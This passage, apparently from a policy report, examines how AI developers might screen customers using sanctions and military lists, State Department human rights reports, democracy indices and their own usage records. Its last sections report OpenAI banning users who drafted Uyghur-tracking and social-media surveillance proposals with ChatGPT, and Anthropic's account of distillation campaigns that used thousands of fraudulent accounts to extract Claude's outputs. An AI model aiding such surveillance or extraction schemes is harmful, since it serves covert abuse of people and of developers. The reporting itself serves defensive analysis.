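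The later explanation comes from unnamed officials. O'Keeffe (2026), in *Pentagon accuses Alibaba, Baidu and BYD, three of China’s biggest companies*, summarises Bloomberg's reporting that a senior White House official called the Pentagon immediately after publication, angry that it had ignored the White House's concerns. President Trump was then due to meet Xi Jinping in late March, and his national security officials thought that dropping the chipmakers just before the meeting would wrongly suggest that the United States no longer considered them a threat. They also feared it would help the two companies at the expense of Micron, an American competitor, and of Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea.

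The two leaders eventually met in Beijing in May. On 8 June, 115 days after the first posting, the Pentagon published the list again. It now had 188 names, and CXMT and YMTC were back on it. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* counts 17 new companies listed in their own right and 48 new subsidiaries of companies already listed. It finds no other important difference from the February version.

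Politics seems to have affected only when Alibaba, Baidu and BYD were listed. The companies had almost four months to lobby and threaten lawsuits, and the presidents held their summit in May, but the Pentagon then listed them anyway. If it had wanted to leave them off the list in exchange for something, the summit would have been the obvious time.

The chipmakers are better evidence for the critics. Nobody has publicly explained why the Pentagon dropped them in February. YMTC had sued to be removed two months earlier, so the Pentagon's lawyers may have doubted that they would win, or someone may have intended the removal as a gesture before the summit. There is also no public sign that either company changed its behaviour between February and June. One of the White House's two reported objections, that the chipmakers were a continuing threat, was at least about the companies themselves, but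 the other, a worry about Micron, would have applied equally if neither had ever sold anything to an army.

The January 2025 list legally stayed in force throughout, so the chipmakers never came off it. A developer that loaded the February notice into its screening software would have wrongly cleared them against this list, although it would still have found YMTC on the Entity List, where Commerce put it in 2022. The error could also have affected other checks. *Department of War Updates Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* (Kobes, Townsend and colleagues, 2026), by lawyers at Holland & Knight, advises exporters to treat a 1260H listing as a sign that the company may be a military end user, which obliges them to investigate before sending it anything under export control.

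A company may be removed from a list for reasons unrelated to politics or innocence. The Pentagon said it removed the ten companies in June because they did not operate in the United States, and the law allows it to list only companies that do. One of the ten was Glarun Technology, a radar maker controlled by the 14th Research Institute of a state-owned electronics group. The Pentagon added the institute to the list in the same update.

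### A rule exchanged for rare earths

The United States and China bargained openly over the Affiliates Rule, which extends certain listings to companies at least half owned by listed parties. The rule took effect on 29 September 2025. A month later, after trade talks with China, the United States announced that it would suspend the rule for a year, and BIS did so on 10 November. In return, China agreed to suspend its new export controls on rare earths, metals needed for magnets, electronics and weapons. *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year*, a memo by Egan, Fisch and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, points out that BIS suspended the rule for everyone, including companies owned by listed parties outside China. A trading firm in Kazakhstan half owned by a listed Russian manufacturer, for example, thus benefited from the deal with China.

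The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but four days earlier BIS filed a notice extending it to 10 January 2027. The notice gives no reason. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) connects the extension to the trade truce, and China's response supports this. On 9 November, Beijing extended its own suspension of six export-control notices, covering some rare earths and battery technology, to the same day in January, according to Makhana Mornings' *China extends a limited export-control pause to January 10* (2026). China later extended a separate suspension of controls on exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until 27 January, according to Wang's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). The Affiliates Rule was still suspended in early December.

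In this case the bargain clearly changed which companies needed licences. But it removed little evidence about those companies, because the rule based a legal duty on a subsidiary's ownership rather than its conduct, and the shareholdings have not changed. A developer that thinks majority ownership by a listed company is a good reason for caution can still add up the shareholdings itself.

### A police laboratory, three people from a spyware business and a court in The Hague

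The clearest example of bargaining over a single listing involved a Chinese police laboratory. In 2020 the US Commerce Department put the Institute of Forensic Science, part of China's Ministry of Public Security, on the Entity List for complicity in abuses against Uyghurs and other minorities in Xinjiang. China complained that the listing obstructed cooperation against drugs. On 15 November 2023 Presidents Biden and Xi met in California and agreed to resume that cooperation, and the next day the Commerce Department took the institute off the list. The State Department's spokesman called the removal appropriate given the steps China was willing to take against trafficking in the chemicals used to make fentanyl.

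Fentanyl was then killing tens of thousands of Americans a year, so the trade may have been a good one. But the spokesman's reason concerned drugs, not the institute's actions in Xinjiang. Since removal takes a unanimous vote, every agency on the committee presumably accepted the exchange. A developer worried about police surveillance would especially want to identify this customer, but screening the institute would have produced a match on 14 November and none a week later, although the laboratory and its staff were the same.

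A removal without an obvious bargain can be just as hard to interpret. In 2024 the Treasury sanctioned people and companies connected with Intellexa, a group that sold the phone spyware Predator. On 30 December 2025 it took Sara Hamou, Andrea Gambazzi and Merom Harpaz, three of those people, off the SDN List. The notice gave only their names and details. A Treasury official then told Reuters that the three had petitioned in the ordinary way and had shown that they had taken steps to separate themselves from Intellexa. If so, the procedure worked as intended, and the removals did not withdraw what the Treasury had said about their earlier work. But the Treasury did not publish the petitions or describe those steps, so outsiders cannot check the official's account or rule out that someone with influence intervened.

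The sanctions on the International Criminal Court involve foreign policy but no dispute about the facts. In 2025 the United States put eight of the court's judges and three of its prosecutors on the SDN List. The State Department said it listed Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, for ruling to authorise arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister, and Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, for ruling to allow an investigation of American personnel in Afghanistan. Nobody denies that they made these rulings, but making them was part of their work as judges.

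Being listed affects a judge in much the same practical ways as it affects an arms dealer. Guillou told Le Monde that Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal had closed his accounts, and that Expedia cancelled his booking at a hotel in France within hours. Prost told the Associated Press that she lost her credit cards, that e-books she had bought disappeared from her device and that Amazon's voice assistant stopped answering her. Without a licence, an American AI developer would have to refuse a listed judge who wants help with a letter, whatever it thinks of the judge.

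### True facts and political motives

Defenders of the lists can rightly reply that a political motive for listing a company does not make the facts behind the listing false. To show that a listing is wrong, a critic has to dispute the evidence. A White House that restores CXMT to a list partly to help Micron, for example, may still be right that CXMT works with the Chinese military.

This answer works best when the government has published its evidence, which it often hasn't. In the public version of its report on DJI, the world's largest drone maker, the Pentagon blacked out all the text under the heading "DJI Contributes to the Chinese Defense Industrial Base". Since a change in the law in December 2024, the Pentagon has had to publish a justification for each name it lists. The justifications in the June 2026 list are mostly short statements that a company is affiliated with some agency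 or holds some official award.

The facts used to justify a listing can be true of many other companies. The published part of the Pentagon's report on DJI relied on the company's status as a National Enterprise Technology Center, which makes it eligible for subsidies and tax breaks. DJI was one of 1,636 such centres, and the whole 1260H list has 188 names, so this kind of state support does not explain why the Pentagon chose DJI and left out most of the others. O'Keeffe notes that Beijing's policy of military-civil fusion could in theory justify listing almost any Chinese company with an American presence. John McEntee, a former Trump official, said that by the same logic Ford and GM would be American military companies. He lobbies for Tencent, which wants to get off the list, but the breadth of the criteria is still a weakness. When thousands of companies could qualify, officials need a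 further reason to pick one, and they don't have to disclose it.

Political bargaining can weaken a list as evidence whether it removes names or adds them, but only adding harmless companies makes a match less reliable. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 companies supply the Chinese military, and that officials who look only at the evidence list 60 of them, plus 9 harmless ones by mistake. About 87 percent of the 69 listed companies are then suppliers. Now suppose that the government, to please Beijing, removes a third of the names without regard to conduct, taking off 20 suppliers and 3 harmless companies. Of the 46 companies still listed, 40 are suppliers, which is again 87 percent, so a match is as strong evidence as before. But 20 of the 23 removed companies are also suppliers, so removal is not evidence that a company is harmless. If the government had instead added 30 harmless companies to the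 original 69 to gain leverage in a negotiation, only 60 of the 99 would be suppliers, or 61 percent, and a match would be much weaker evidence.

These numbers are invented, but most of the known bargains resemble the removals. The government delayed listing DeepSeek, took the forensic institute off and suspended the Affiliates Rule, and each decision meant fewer companies faced restrictions. Critics have much stronger evidence that bargaining removes companies or keeps them off the list than that officials add harmless companies for leverage. Companies often allege such additions, and China's announcement of sanctions on ten American military-related companies two weeks after the June list raises the suspicion that both governments make them. A developer should not treat a newly removed company as safe unless the agency says what changed.

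### What courts have corrected

A company that thinks its listing is wrong can sue, and a judge can review evidence that the public can't see. Recent lawsuits against the Pentagon have had mixed results.

| Company | Result in court | Effect on the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi | Won an injunction in March 2021 | Removed |
| WuXi AppTec | Won an injunction on 7 August 2026 | Removed in November 2026 |
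| DJI | Lost in 2025; partly won on appeal on 14 August 2026 | Stayed in place |
| Hesai | Lost in 2025; won on appeal on 18 August 2026 | Stayed in place |
| Alibaba | Challenge to its listing undecided | Stayed in place |

Xiaomi, a phone maker, successfully challenged in court its place on a predecessor of the 1260H list, which barred Americans from buying its shares. The Pentagon's evidence included a Chinese state award to the company's founder for services to socialism and the company's plans to invest in AI and 5G. A federal judge in Washington found this evidence far too weak to show a link to the military. The Pentagon stopped contesting the case, and Xiaomi was off the list by the end of May 2021.

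For the next few years the Pentagon did better in court, partly because the 1260H law defines a military company broadly. Judges also defer to the Pentagon, upholding a listing if a reasonable person could accept the evidence as adequate, even if they would have decided differently themselves. In the DJI case, the appeal court let the Pentagon infer from a news article about technology centres that the company was receiving the benefits it was eligible for. A company can therefore lose in court even when the evidence against it is slight, so a developer learns little from a failed lawsuit beyond what it knew from the listing.

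DJI also argued that the Pentagon had singled it out, since it believed that Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell were technology centres too and made products with military uses. The court replied that the Pentagon does not have to investigate every comparable company before listing one. This is a sensible legal rule, because agencies could hardly list anyone without it. But it means that judges will not normally ask why one company is listed and a similar one isn't, even though that comparison is what would reveal a political bargain. The court did, however, side with DJI about the blacked-out section. A lower judge had upheld it using arguments that the Pentagon's lawyers supplied afterwards, and the appeal court sent the case back so that the judge could examine the Pentagon's actual reasons.

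WTTL's *Chinese Sensor Firm Gets DoD Relief* recounts a 2024 Financial Times report that the Pentagon would take Hesai, which makes laser sensors for cars, off the list because government lawyers doubted they could win in court. That October the Pentagon removed Hesai and put it back the same day with new reasons. In August 2026 the appeals court found that procedure unconstitutional. Judge Garcia (2026), in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, wrote that the Pentagon should have shown Hesai the unclassified evidence and let it respond before making the decision final. The Pentagon had objected that a warning would give companies time to hide their owners or move assets into new firms. That fear is reasonable in general, but the court wanted the Pentagon to explain why it applied to a publicly traded company that already knew it was under suspicion.

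DJI had lost the same constitutional claim four days earlier. Its lawyers argued only that the listing had largely shut it out of its business, which was hard to believe because DJI held, by one estimate, 90 percent of the world's consumer drone market. Hesai's lawyers instead cited the automatic ban on Pentagon contracts. The same court ruled differently on the two claims because the lawyers had argued them differently. Neither ruling depended on what the companies had done for the Chinese military. The court left Hesai's listing in place while the Pentagon repeats the procedure.

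The WuXi AppTec case did concern the facts. WuXi develops and makes drugs for hundreds of American companies, and the Pentagon had said the Chinese state indirectly owned it. Bureaucracy Times' *The Pentagon Mistook a Fund's Portfolio for a Company's Owner* (2026) reports that Judge James Boasberg found the Pentagon had mistaken the share of a fund's portfolio invested in WuXi for the share of WuXi that the fund owned. The two can be very different. For example, a fund that puts 10 percent of its $1 billion into a company worth $50 billion owns 0.2 percent of that company.

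WuXi had also called its listing "the product of political pressure", ABC News' *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* (2026) reports. It had grounds for suspicion, because leaders of a congressional committee on China had demanded the listing for years. But the judge could check the mistake about the fund regardless of what had prompted the listing. The correction was slow and perhaps temporary. The Pentagon removed WuXi three months after the order, "without prejudice to relisting", according to its notice, quoted in Zhang's *WuXi AppTec removed from US military company list after court order* (2026). The judge had allowed for relisting if the Pentagon described its evidence accurately, according to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says Pentagon Removed WuXi AppTec After Court Injunction* (2026).

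Alibaba sued in June 2026 and has won two rulings, but it is still on the Pentagon's list. The Pentagon says that Alibaba is affiliated with the body that oversees China's state-owned companies and with the industry ministry. Alibaba denies any relationship with the first and says that every company in China, including American ones, has to comply with the second: "A regulator is not an affiliate." No judge has ruled on that argument yet. Both rulings concern a separate law, which bars the Pentagon from doing business with companies that employ a listed company's lobbyists. In July a federal judge in California temporarily ordered the Pentagon not to enforce that law against Alibaba (Cao, 2026, *Alibaba wins reprieve on US lobbying after Pentagon blacklisted companies*), and on 26 October the court issued a longer-lasting injunction. The court will decide separately whether Alibaba comes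 off the list (Morningstar, 2026, *Alibaba Scores U.S. Legal Win in Pentagon Lobbying Ban Challenge*), so a developer would be wrong to treat the October injunction as clearing the company.

CXMT also sued in August, according to Evertiq's *CXMT sues Pentagon over ‘Chinese military company’ designation* (2026). Companies on the Entity List have a harder time challenging their listing in court, because Congress exempted export-control decisions from the general statute that people use to challenge federal agencies. They can still raise constitutional objections.

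All of these lawsuits come from companies that want to get off a list. Courts offer no similar remedy when politics keeps an organization off one. The organization itself, such as DeepSeek, has no reason to sue, and outsiders would struggle to show that the omission had injured them. For the same reasons, nobody was in a position to sue over the forensic institute's removal.

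## State human rights reports as a screening source

When the Commerce Department took a Chinese police laboratory off the Entity List in 2023, developers that relied on lists lost their warning about it, but the State Department kept writing about abuses in Xinjiang. According to Zhu and Van Schaack's *The Trump Administration's Subversion of the State Department's Human Rights Reporting*, the department's chapter on China for 2024 still dealt mainly with genocide and crimes against humanity against Uyghurs and other groups. The annual human rights reports can therefore preserve evidence of abuses after diplomacy has taken an entity off a list. They also describe governments that no American agency would consider sanctioning. But each chapter is a narrative, often dozens of pages long, and a developer has to work out what it means for a decision about one applicant.

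### From a narrative to a threshold

Congress asked for the reports because it wanted to stop sending aid to abusive governments. The Congressional Research Service's *Global Human Rights* (2025) traces them to two provisions that Congress added to the Foreign Assistance Act in 1974 and 1975. The provisions are meant to withhold security and development aid from governments that engage in "a consistent pattern of gross violations of internationally recognized human rights", and they require the Secretary of State to send Congress a "full and complete report" on the countries receiving aid. In 1979 Congress extended the reporting to all other members of the United Nations.

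The department's human rights bureau starts each edition by sending instructions to the embassies. Embassy officers write the first drafts, using information from local officials, campaign groups, international organisations and others. Staff in Washington then edit the drafts and agree the wording with the embassies and other parts of the department. These presumably include the offices that manage relations with the government in question, so a chapter can become milder at this stage even if nobody adds false information.

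The law contains a threshold, but the department has never stated in the reports which governments cross it. Officials have also rarely used the reports to restrict aid, according to the Congressional Research Service. Congress did require the department to publicly name problem governments for its later reports on human trafficking and religious freedom. The human rights reports don't rank or compare countries, so a developer has to set its own threshold.

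A developer deciding which police forces to refuse could get opposite results from the same State Department chapter, depending on its rule. It could read only the executive summary and refuse a force if the department found credible reports of significant abuses, or read the whole chapter and refuse if the department recorded allegations against the police. In the summary on El Salvador for 2024, the department wrote that there were "no credible reports of significant human rights abuses", so the Salvadoran police would pass under the first rule. They would fail under the second, because the department noted later in the chapter that by 16 August the national police had registered 23 complaints of sexual abuse, 19 of violence against women and four of child abuse, all allegedly by police officers.

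Both rules have serious faults. The summary rule makes the decision depend on one sentence written in Washington. It would probably have excluded the same police force a year earlier, when the department described arbitrary detention, torture and deaths in custody in El Salvador. The other rule treats 46 unproven complaints as a finding, and it penalises police forces for recording complaints at all. People in North Korea have no safe way to file a complaint, so a developer that counted complaints would find few or none there. A more careful rule could weigh the severity of each abuse and the strength of the evidence, but the developer would then have to make most of the judgments itself.

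### The edition of August 2025

The department published its reports on 2024 on 12 August 2025, 168 days after the legal deadline. It often misses the deadline, but usually by only a month or two. According to CBS News' *State Dept. human rights reports scale back criticism of El Salvador*, officials had largely finished the reports by the end of the Biden administration, and the Trump administration then revised them. The Wall Street Journal's *State Department Issues Human-Rights Report Reflecting Trump Priorities* attributes the delay to fierce arguments between political appointees and career officials who resisted some of the edits.

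The revised edition has no dedicated sections on fair trials, privacy, freedom of assembly, freedom of movement or elections, among other subjects. For an AI developer, the loss of the privacy section probably matters most, because that was where the department described phone tapping, spyware and the monitoring of social media. A developer that checks whether a police force abuses surveillance technology may now find nothing, and could mistake the omission for evidence that there is no abuse.

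Most chapters also became much shorter. An NPR analysis in WBHM's *State Department slashes its annual reports on human rights* put the new reports at about a third of the previous length, with cuts of more than 75 percent for El Salvador and Moldova. Zhu and Van Schaack found that the chapter on Israel went from 103 pages to nine. The new chapter did not mention civilian deaths from the war in Gaza.

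The department said it had "streamlined" the reports to make them more useful, follow the law more closely and match the president's executive orders. Inside Climate News' *US Guts Criticism of Indigenous Rights Abuses, Mentions of Climate Change* quotes a spokesperson saying that the new edition provided what Congress had originally asked for, "rather than an expansive list of politically biased demands and assertions". Senior officials also told The Wall Street Journal that they had not avoided reporting abuses by partners such as Saudi Arabia. Michael Posner, who oversaw the reports from 2009 to 2013, replied that the new ones contained more cherry-picking than before.

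The department has a point about length. A former assistant secretary of state, writing in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Country Reports on Human Rights Practices*, recalls that the annual volume had already passed 1,500 pages in the early 1980s. He complains that the reports became both long and unbalanced, and calls an edition issued under Trump "a creditable effort", though he criticises the administration's lack of interest in human rights. Amnesty International's *The State of the World's Human Rights* (2026) tells readers not to compare countries by the length of their entries. Page counts are also poor evidence of favouritism here. The department cut the chapter on Russia by more than half, and it cut Moldova's about as heavily as El Salvador's, although the White House did not particularly favour Moldova's government.

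The reports' conclusions are better evidence of political influence. The State Department wrote that human rights in Hungary had "deteriorated" in 2023, then found no credible reports of significant abuses there in 2024. Viktor Orbán, an ally of President Trump, governed Hungary in both years. Axios' *State Department releases scaled-back human rights reports* (2025) describes how the edition covering 2024 found worse conditions in several European countries, partly because of restrictions on speech, and accused a Brazilian judge of "disproportionately suppressing" supporters of former president Jair Bolsonaro. Trump had demanded an end to the charges against Bolsonaro. Washington Examiner's *State Department releases first human rights report after reshuffling* adds that Qatar, a useful mediator for the United States, largely escaped the criticism it usually receives.

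El Salvador's emergency powers, which had suspended basic constitutional rights since March 2022, were still in force throughout 2024, so it is hard to see what change in conditions would justify the report's shift from describing torture and deaths in custody to finding no credible reports of significant abuses. El Salvador had meanwhile agreed to jail people whom the United States deported. Van Schaack served as an ambassador under Biden, and she and Zhu used ChatGPT to compare the editions, but the passages they quote are public, so anyone can check them.

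Global News reports that the department still criticised widespread abuses in China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, so the new edition has some use. But a developer that applied the summary rule would have cleared the Salvadoran and Hungarian police while scrutinising the British and German police more closely.

### New instructions for the edition covering 2025

In November 2025 the department reportedly told embassies to cover several subjects that had never been in the reports. The Congressional Research Service's *Democracy and Human Rights Promotion in the Trump Administration's Foreign Policy* (2026) lists diversity policies, the prevalence of abortion, gender-transition surgery among children, and mass migration. The department had said it removed coverage of fair trials and elections from the previous edition to keep closer to legal requirements. Adding subjects that no statute requires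 weakens that defence.

In February 2026, dozens of House members accused the department of directing embassies to "recast human rights protections as human rights abuses" (Williams, Ocasio-Cortez and colleagues, 2026, *Congressional Letter on Human Rights Reporting on Abortion*). They reminded Secretary of State Marco Rubio that as a senator in 2013 he had praised the reports for exposing the denial of political rights to minorities. The administration disagrees with them about what a human right is, and a developer can't settle that argument but can take a side by accident. If the developer's software counts the abuses in each chapter, and the department starts counting public funding for abortion as one, the software will mark down countries such as France even though nobody at the company decided that it should.

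Embassies may also lose some of their best sources. The department reportedly told staff not to cite organisations or media outlets that promote transgender rights, racial justice or diversity policies, according to Amnesty International USA's *Rights Groups Raise Alarm Over Reports of State Department's Restriction* (2026). That would presumably rule out Human Rights Watch, which reported on iFlytek's voice database in 2017, two years before Commerce listed the company. An embassy might still learn of such a case on its own, but fewer people in Washington could check it because the department has closed most offices of its human rights bureau.

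The edition covering 2025 was due on 25 February 2026 but had not appeared by 2 July. A developer that consulted the latest edition that day would have read about events at least 18 months old.

### Older evidence of favouritism

Asylum lawyers at CGRS (2025), a research centre in San Francisco, write that people generally regarded the older reports as credible, neutral and reliable. Political scientists have tested that reputation with the Political Terror Scale. Its coders read a report on a country and grade the country from 1, where people are secure under the rule of law and torture is rare, to 5, where the state terrorises the whole population. They grade the State Department's chapter and Amnesty International's entry separately. If a country gets a 2 based on the department's text and a 3 based on Amnesty's, the department's account was one point milder.

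In *How Are These Pictures Different?* (2001), Steven Poe, Sabine Carey and Tanya Vazquez compared grades based on State Department and Amnesty International reports for 1976 to 1995. The grades were usually close, but the department was sometimes kinder than Amnesty to America's friends and trading partners, and harsher to left-wing governments. The differences shrank over the years, which fits the view that the department's reports improved.

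A gap between the two sources doesn't show which of them is wrong, because Amnesty might have been too hard on America's allies. *The Strategic Determinants of U.S. Human Rights Reporting* (Nancy Qian and David Yanagizawa, 2009) addresses part of this problem by measuring how the gap changed when the Cold War ended and many allies became less valuable to Washington. As an invented example, suppose the State Department was milder than Amnesty by 0.5 points on allies and 0.1 on other countries during the Cold War, and by 0.2 and 0.1 afterwards. The gap shrank by 0.3 for allies and didn't change for the others, so the method attributes 0.3 points of leniency to the Cold War alliance. If Amnesty was always too harsh on allies by the same amount, that bias cancels out, but the method would go wrong if Amnesty changed its treatment of allies around the end of the Cold War.

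Qian and Yanagizawa found that being a Cold War ally significantly improved a country's grade from the department relative to its grade from Amnesty. A developer can therefore give more weight to a harsh chapter on a friendly government than to a mild one, because the officials who wrote the harsh chapter had reasons to hold back. But which governments count as friendly depends on the administration. In the August 2025 edition, the department was hard on Britain and Germany, both treaty allies, and gentle with Hungary, so correcting for formal alliances would have made that edition more misleading.

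Grades also drift because the way people collect information changes. Christopher Fariss argued in 2014 that monitors had become better at finding abuses and stricter about what they counted, which hid continuing improvement in human rights around the world. If so, a fixed cut-off would exclude more countries over time even if no country's conduct got worse. The 2025 cuts to the reports probably push grades in the opposite direction, at least for countries where the department left out most of the detail.

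### The 2020 guidance and NSO's country scores

In September 2020 the State Department issued voluntary guidance for American companies selling products with surveillance capabilities to foreign governments. The guidance, based on the United Nations principles on companies' human rights duties, advised sellers to review the buyer's human rights record before a sale and listed the department's own country reports among the sources. It also advised them to look at the laws under which the buyer operated, check resellers, write safeguards into the contract and keep a channel open for complaints after the sale. Five years later the department dropped the reports' privacy sections, which these sellers would probably have read first.

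The Israeli company NSO, which makes the phone spyware Pegasus, is a useful test of country scoring because it says it sells only to governments, and a country's record should reveal more about its government than about other customers. In its *Transparency and Responsibility Report* (2021), NSO said it scored countries using outside indices and also reviewed the particular customer and product. It reported 60 customers in 40 countries. It also said it had rejected sales worth more than $300 million after human rights reviews and had cut off five customers since 2016. Outsiders can't check how well the scoring worked because NSO does not publish its customers' names or their scores.

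Outside researchers can examine phones for spyware. In January 2022 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, and Access Now reported finding NSO's Pegasus spyware on the phones of 35 journalists and activists in El Salvador. The infections dated from July 2020 to November 2021, when NSO's review process was already in place. Many of the victims worked for El Faro, a news site that had investigated the government's dealings with gangs. The Salvadoran government denied using Pegasus, and Citizen Lab had strong circumstantial evidence but no proof of who was responsible.

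Saudi Arabia has scored among the lowest in the world on almost every index of political freedom. In 2018 Citizen Lab linked a Saudi operator to the infection of a phone belonging to Omar Abdulaziz, a dissident in Canada who was in touch with the journalist Jamal Khashoggi. Saudi agents killed Khashoggi that October. The New York Times reported in 2022 that NSO cut off Saudi Arabia's access after the killing and restored it in 2019. If NSO was scoring countries by then, either its threshold was so low that it excluded hardly anyone or somebody ignored the score.

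Freedom House, by contrast, rated Poland Free throughout the years in which Polish security services used Pegasus. One target was Krzysztof Brejza, who was running the main opposition party's election campaign in 2019. After a change of government, Poland's prosecutor general reported in 2024 that the services had used Pegasus against 578 people between 2017 and 2022. Some may have been legitimate suspects, but targeting a parliamentary campaign manager is clearly the kind of misuse that NSO's reviews were supposed to prevent.

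A stricter score threshold would have kept Pegasus out of Saudi Arabia. A threshold strict enough to keep it out of Poland would have required NSO to refuse a European Union member with a fairly good score, along with every country that scored worse. Narrower evidence could have helped: which service wanted the software, who supervised that service, and whether judges knew what they were approving when they signed a surveillance order. NSO says it reviewed the customer as well as the country, so either it did not ask about these things or it accepted the answers.

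### Other indices and other governments

A developer that no longer trusts the State Department's reports can use several sources besides Freedom House's ratings. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, publishes hundreds of measures of how governments behave. Amnesty International and the European Union's diplomatic service publish annual reports in prose.

| Source | What a developer gets | When the edition on 2025 appeared | Main weakness for screening |
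|---|---|---|---|
| State Department | A chapter per country, no score | Not by 2 July 2026 | Mild on governments in favour with the White House |
| Freedom House | A score and one of three ratings | 19 March 2026 | One rating covers everyone in the country |
| V-Dem | Hundreds of measures, with margins of error | Usually March | Many measures rest on experts' opinions |
| Amnesty | Entries on countries it monitored, no score | April 2026 | No entry does not mean no abuse |
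| European Union | A general report and country reports, no score | August 2026 for the general report | The authors are diplomats |

Freedom House published within 78 days of the end of 2025, going by the date in humanrightsdefenders.blog (2026), whereas the EEAS's *2025 EU Report on Human Rights and Democracy Annual Report* (2026) came out on 11 August. Even the quickest annual index is slow for screening. If a government begins arresting journalists in January, its rating will not reflect the arrests until the following spring.

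Freedom House has also shown bias. In 2016, Nils Steiner compared its scores with those of other democracy indices and found that it had rated countries with closer ties to the United States more generously, mainly before the late 1980s. The evidence for later years was weaker. Freedom House has long depended heavily on American government money, but it still published *Assessing the Damage from Changes to the US State Department's Human Rights Reports*, a sharp criticism of the August 2025 edition. A single rating is also a coarse measure for companies that, like OpenAI and Anthropic, already serve dozens of countries rated Not Free.

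V-Dem is better suited to the job. It generally has several experts answer each question about a country, then uses a statistical model to adjust for differences in how strict they are. It also publishes the remaining uncertainty, so a developer can see when two countries' scores are too close to tell apart. Some of its questions are specific enough to be useful, such as how extensively a government monitors political content on social media. The experts could still all be wrong in the same direction. Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024) that more objective measures, such as whether incumbents lose elections, showed much less global decline in democracy than expert ratings did, and that experts might have become more pessimistic. V-Dem's researchers dispute this, partly because modern autocrats can weaken democracy without changing the things that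 are easy to count.

Reading several governments' reports together helps less than it seems to, because they can all miss the same abuses. Suppose that the American, British and European reports each have a 30 percent chance of missing a serious abuse. If their mistakes were independent, all three would miss it only 2.7 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). But embassies in the same capital talk to the same campaign groups, and their governments often want to stay on good terms with the same ally, so the chance that all three miss it could be much closer to 30 percent. Freedom House notes that many of the groups cited in the State Department's reports have cut back sharply after losing American funding. When one of these groups closes, every government loses it as a source. A developer learns more when reports disagree, for example when the State Department clears El Salvador and Amnesty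 does not, because it then knows where to look more closely.

Even a perfect index would describe a customer's country rather than the customer. Suppose, hypothetically, that 30 of 10,000 private firms from a country with a bad record would do serious harm, compared with 10 of 10,000 from a country with a good record. The rating is informative, since a firm from the badly rated country is three times as likely to be harmful. But a developer that refused every firm from that country would turn away 9,970 harmless firms to stop 30 harmful ones, and it would still serve the 10 harmful firms from the other country.

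The same rating is far more useful when the applicants are police forces. If 40 out of 100 police agencies in the badly rated country would misuse the model, refusing them all turns away only 60 harmless customers, or one and a half for each harmful one. That may well be justified for a model that can search intercepted messages. Refusing every agency would still treat a laboratory that identifies earthquake victims the same as one that builds a DNA database of an ethnic minority, and both could belong to the same ministry.

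## What a developer learns from its own records

A police laboratory that identifies earthquake victims and one that builds a DNA database of a minority get the same country rating, but they would probably ask a language model for different things, and a developer that serves both may be able to see the difference. A developer's own evidence is what it learns about a customer from usage, accounts, payments and inquiries rather than from a list. This evidence can be as weak as a single alert from monitoring software, or strong enough that American developers have accused some of China's best-known AI companies by name.

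### What each kind of evidence can establish

| Evidence | Identity | Purpose | Ties to a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated flag | Nothing new | A request resembled misuse | Nothing |
| Cluster of linked accounts | One operator probably runs them, perhaps a reseller | Sometimes a shared aim | Nothing by itself |
| Investigated case | Sometimes a named company or person | Often fairly clear | Seldom more than an employer |
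| Customer's own disclosure | Whatever the customer admits | Convincing if the admission is damaging | Sometimes a named client, who may not exist |
| Credible outside reporting | Often an institution, but not its account | What the institution does elsewhere | Often the best evidence available |

A flag is a reason to review an account but rarely a good reason to close it, because attackers and defenders send similar requests. Linked accounts are more suspicious, because someone who runs hundreds of accounts under different names is usually hiding something. But they may only be hiding a resale business, whose customers include students as well as AI laboratories.

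A disclosure deserves more trust when it goes against the customer's interest. The logistics company in Singapore gained nothing by naming its Shenzhen parent, so the developer can probably believe that disclosure. The company's statement that it wants to translate shipping documents is weaker evidence, because any applicant would say that. After six months of service, the developer could compare the statement with what the company actually sends. A developer that refuses all Chinese-owned firms never collects this evidence.

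Outside reporting can be most useful on ties to a state, which usage records seldom reveal. In July 2026 MyJoyOnline carried a Reuters review of papers and patents, some of them compiled by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group. It found that researchers linked to the Chinese military widely use distillation to build their own small, specialised models. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) extended the search in November to more than 300 documents, including recruitment notices and company disclosures. A scientist who publishes such work in a journal discloses an employer and a purpose. But the paper may not identify an account, and the scientist may have used a public collection of model outputs without ever being the developer's customer.

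### Two surveillance proposals

OpenAI has banned users after they explained their purpose to ChatGPT. Its *PRC-linked abuse* (1 October 2025) describes a user who wanted help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The system would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of journeys by people the authorities considered Uyghur-related and high-risk, a category the proposal did not define.

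A second user asked for project plans and promotional material for a "probe" that would scan Facebook, X, YouTube and other sites for political, ethnic and religious content, supposedly for a government client. The user may have been in China and hiding it. In February 2025, OpenAI had reported a similar case in which the operators of a monitoring tool claimed to be building it for Chinese security forces.

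In both October cases, the purpose is fairly clear because the users wrote it down, but the users' identities are much less clear. OpenAI thought the first user was "likely connected to a government entity" but could not confirm that any agency had used either tool. A contractor may exaggerate its official connections to win business, and an employee may draft a proposal that no superior ever reads. Neither user asked ChatGPT to carry out the surveillance, and the first did not ask for help building the system either. OpenAI therefore stopped some paperwork and may have learned of a plan that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

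No list would have identified these users by name. They appeared to be individuals, and OpenAI saw no sign that an institution had adopted its models on a large scale. But OpenAI chose which bans to publish and called them a limited snapshot, so the report gives little idea of how common such requests are. Some of the reported requests failed. One user asked who funded an X account critical of the Chinese government, and another asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, which answered neither question.

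### The campaigns Anthropic says it found

The distillation cases involve far more data. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000, or about 1 percent, to DeepSeek, the most famous of the three.

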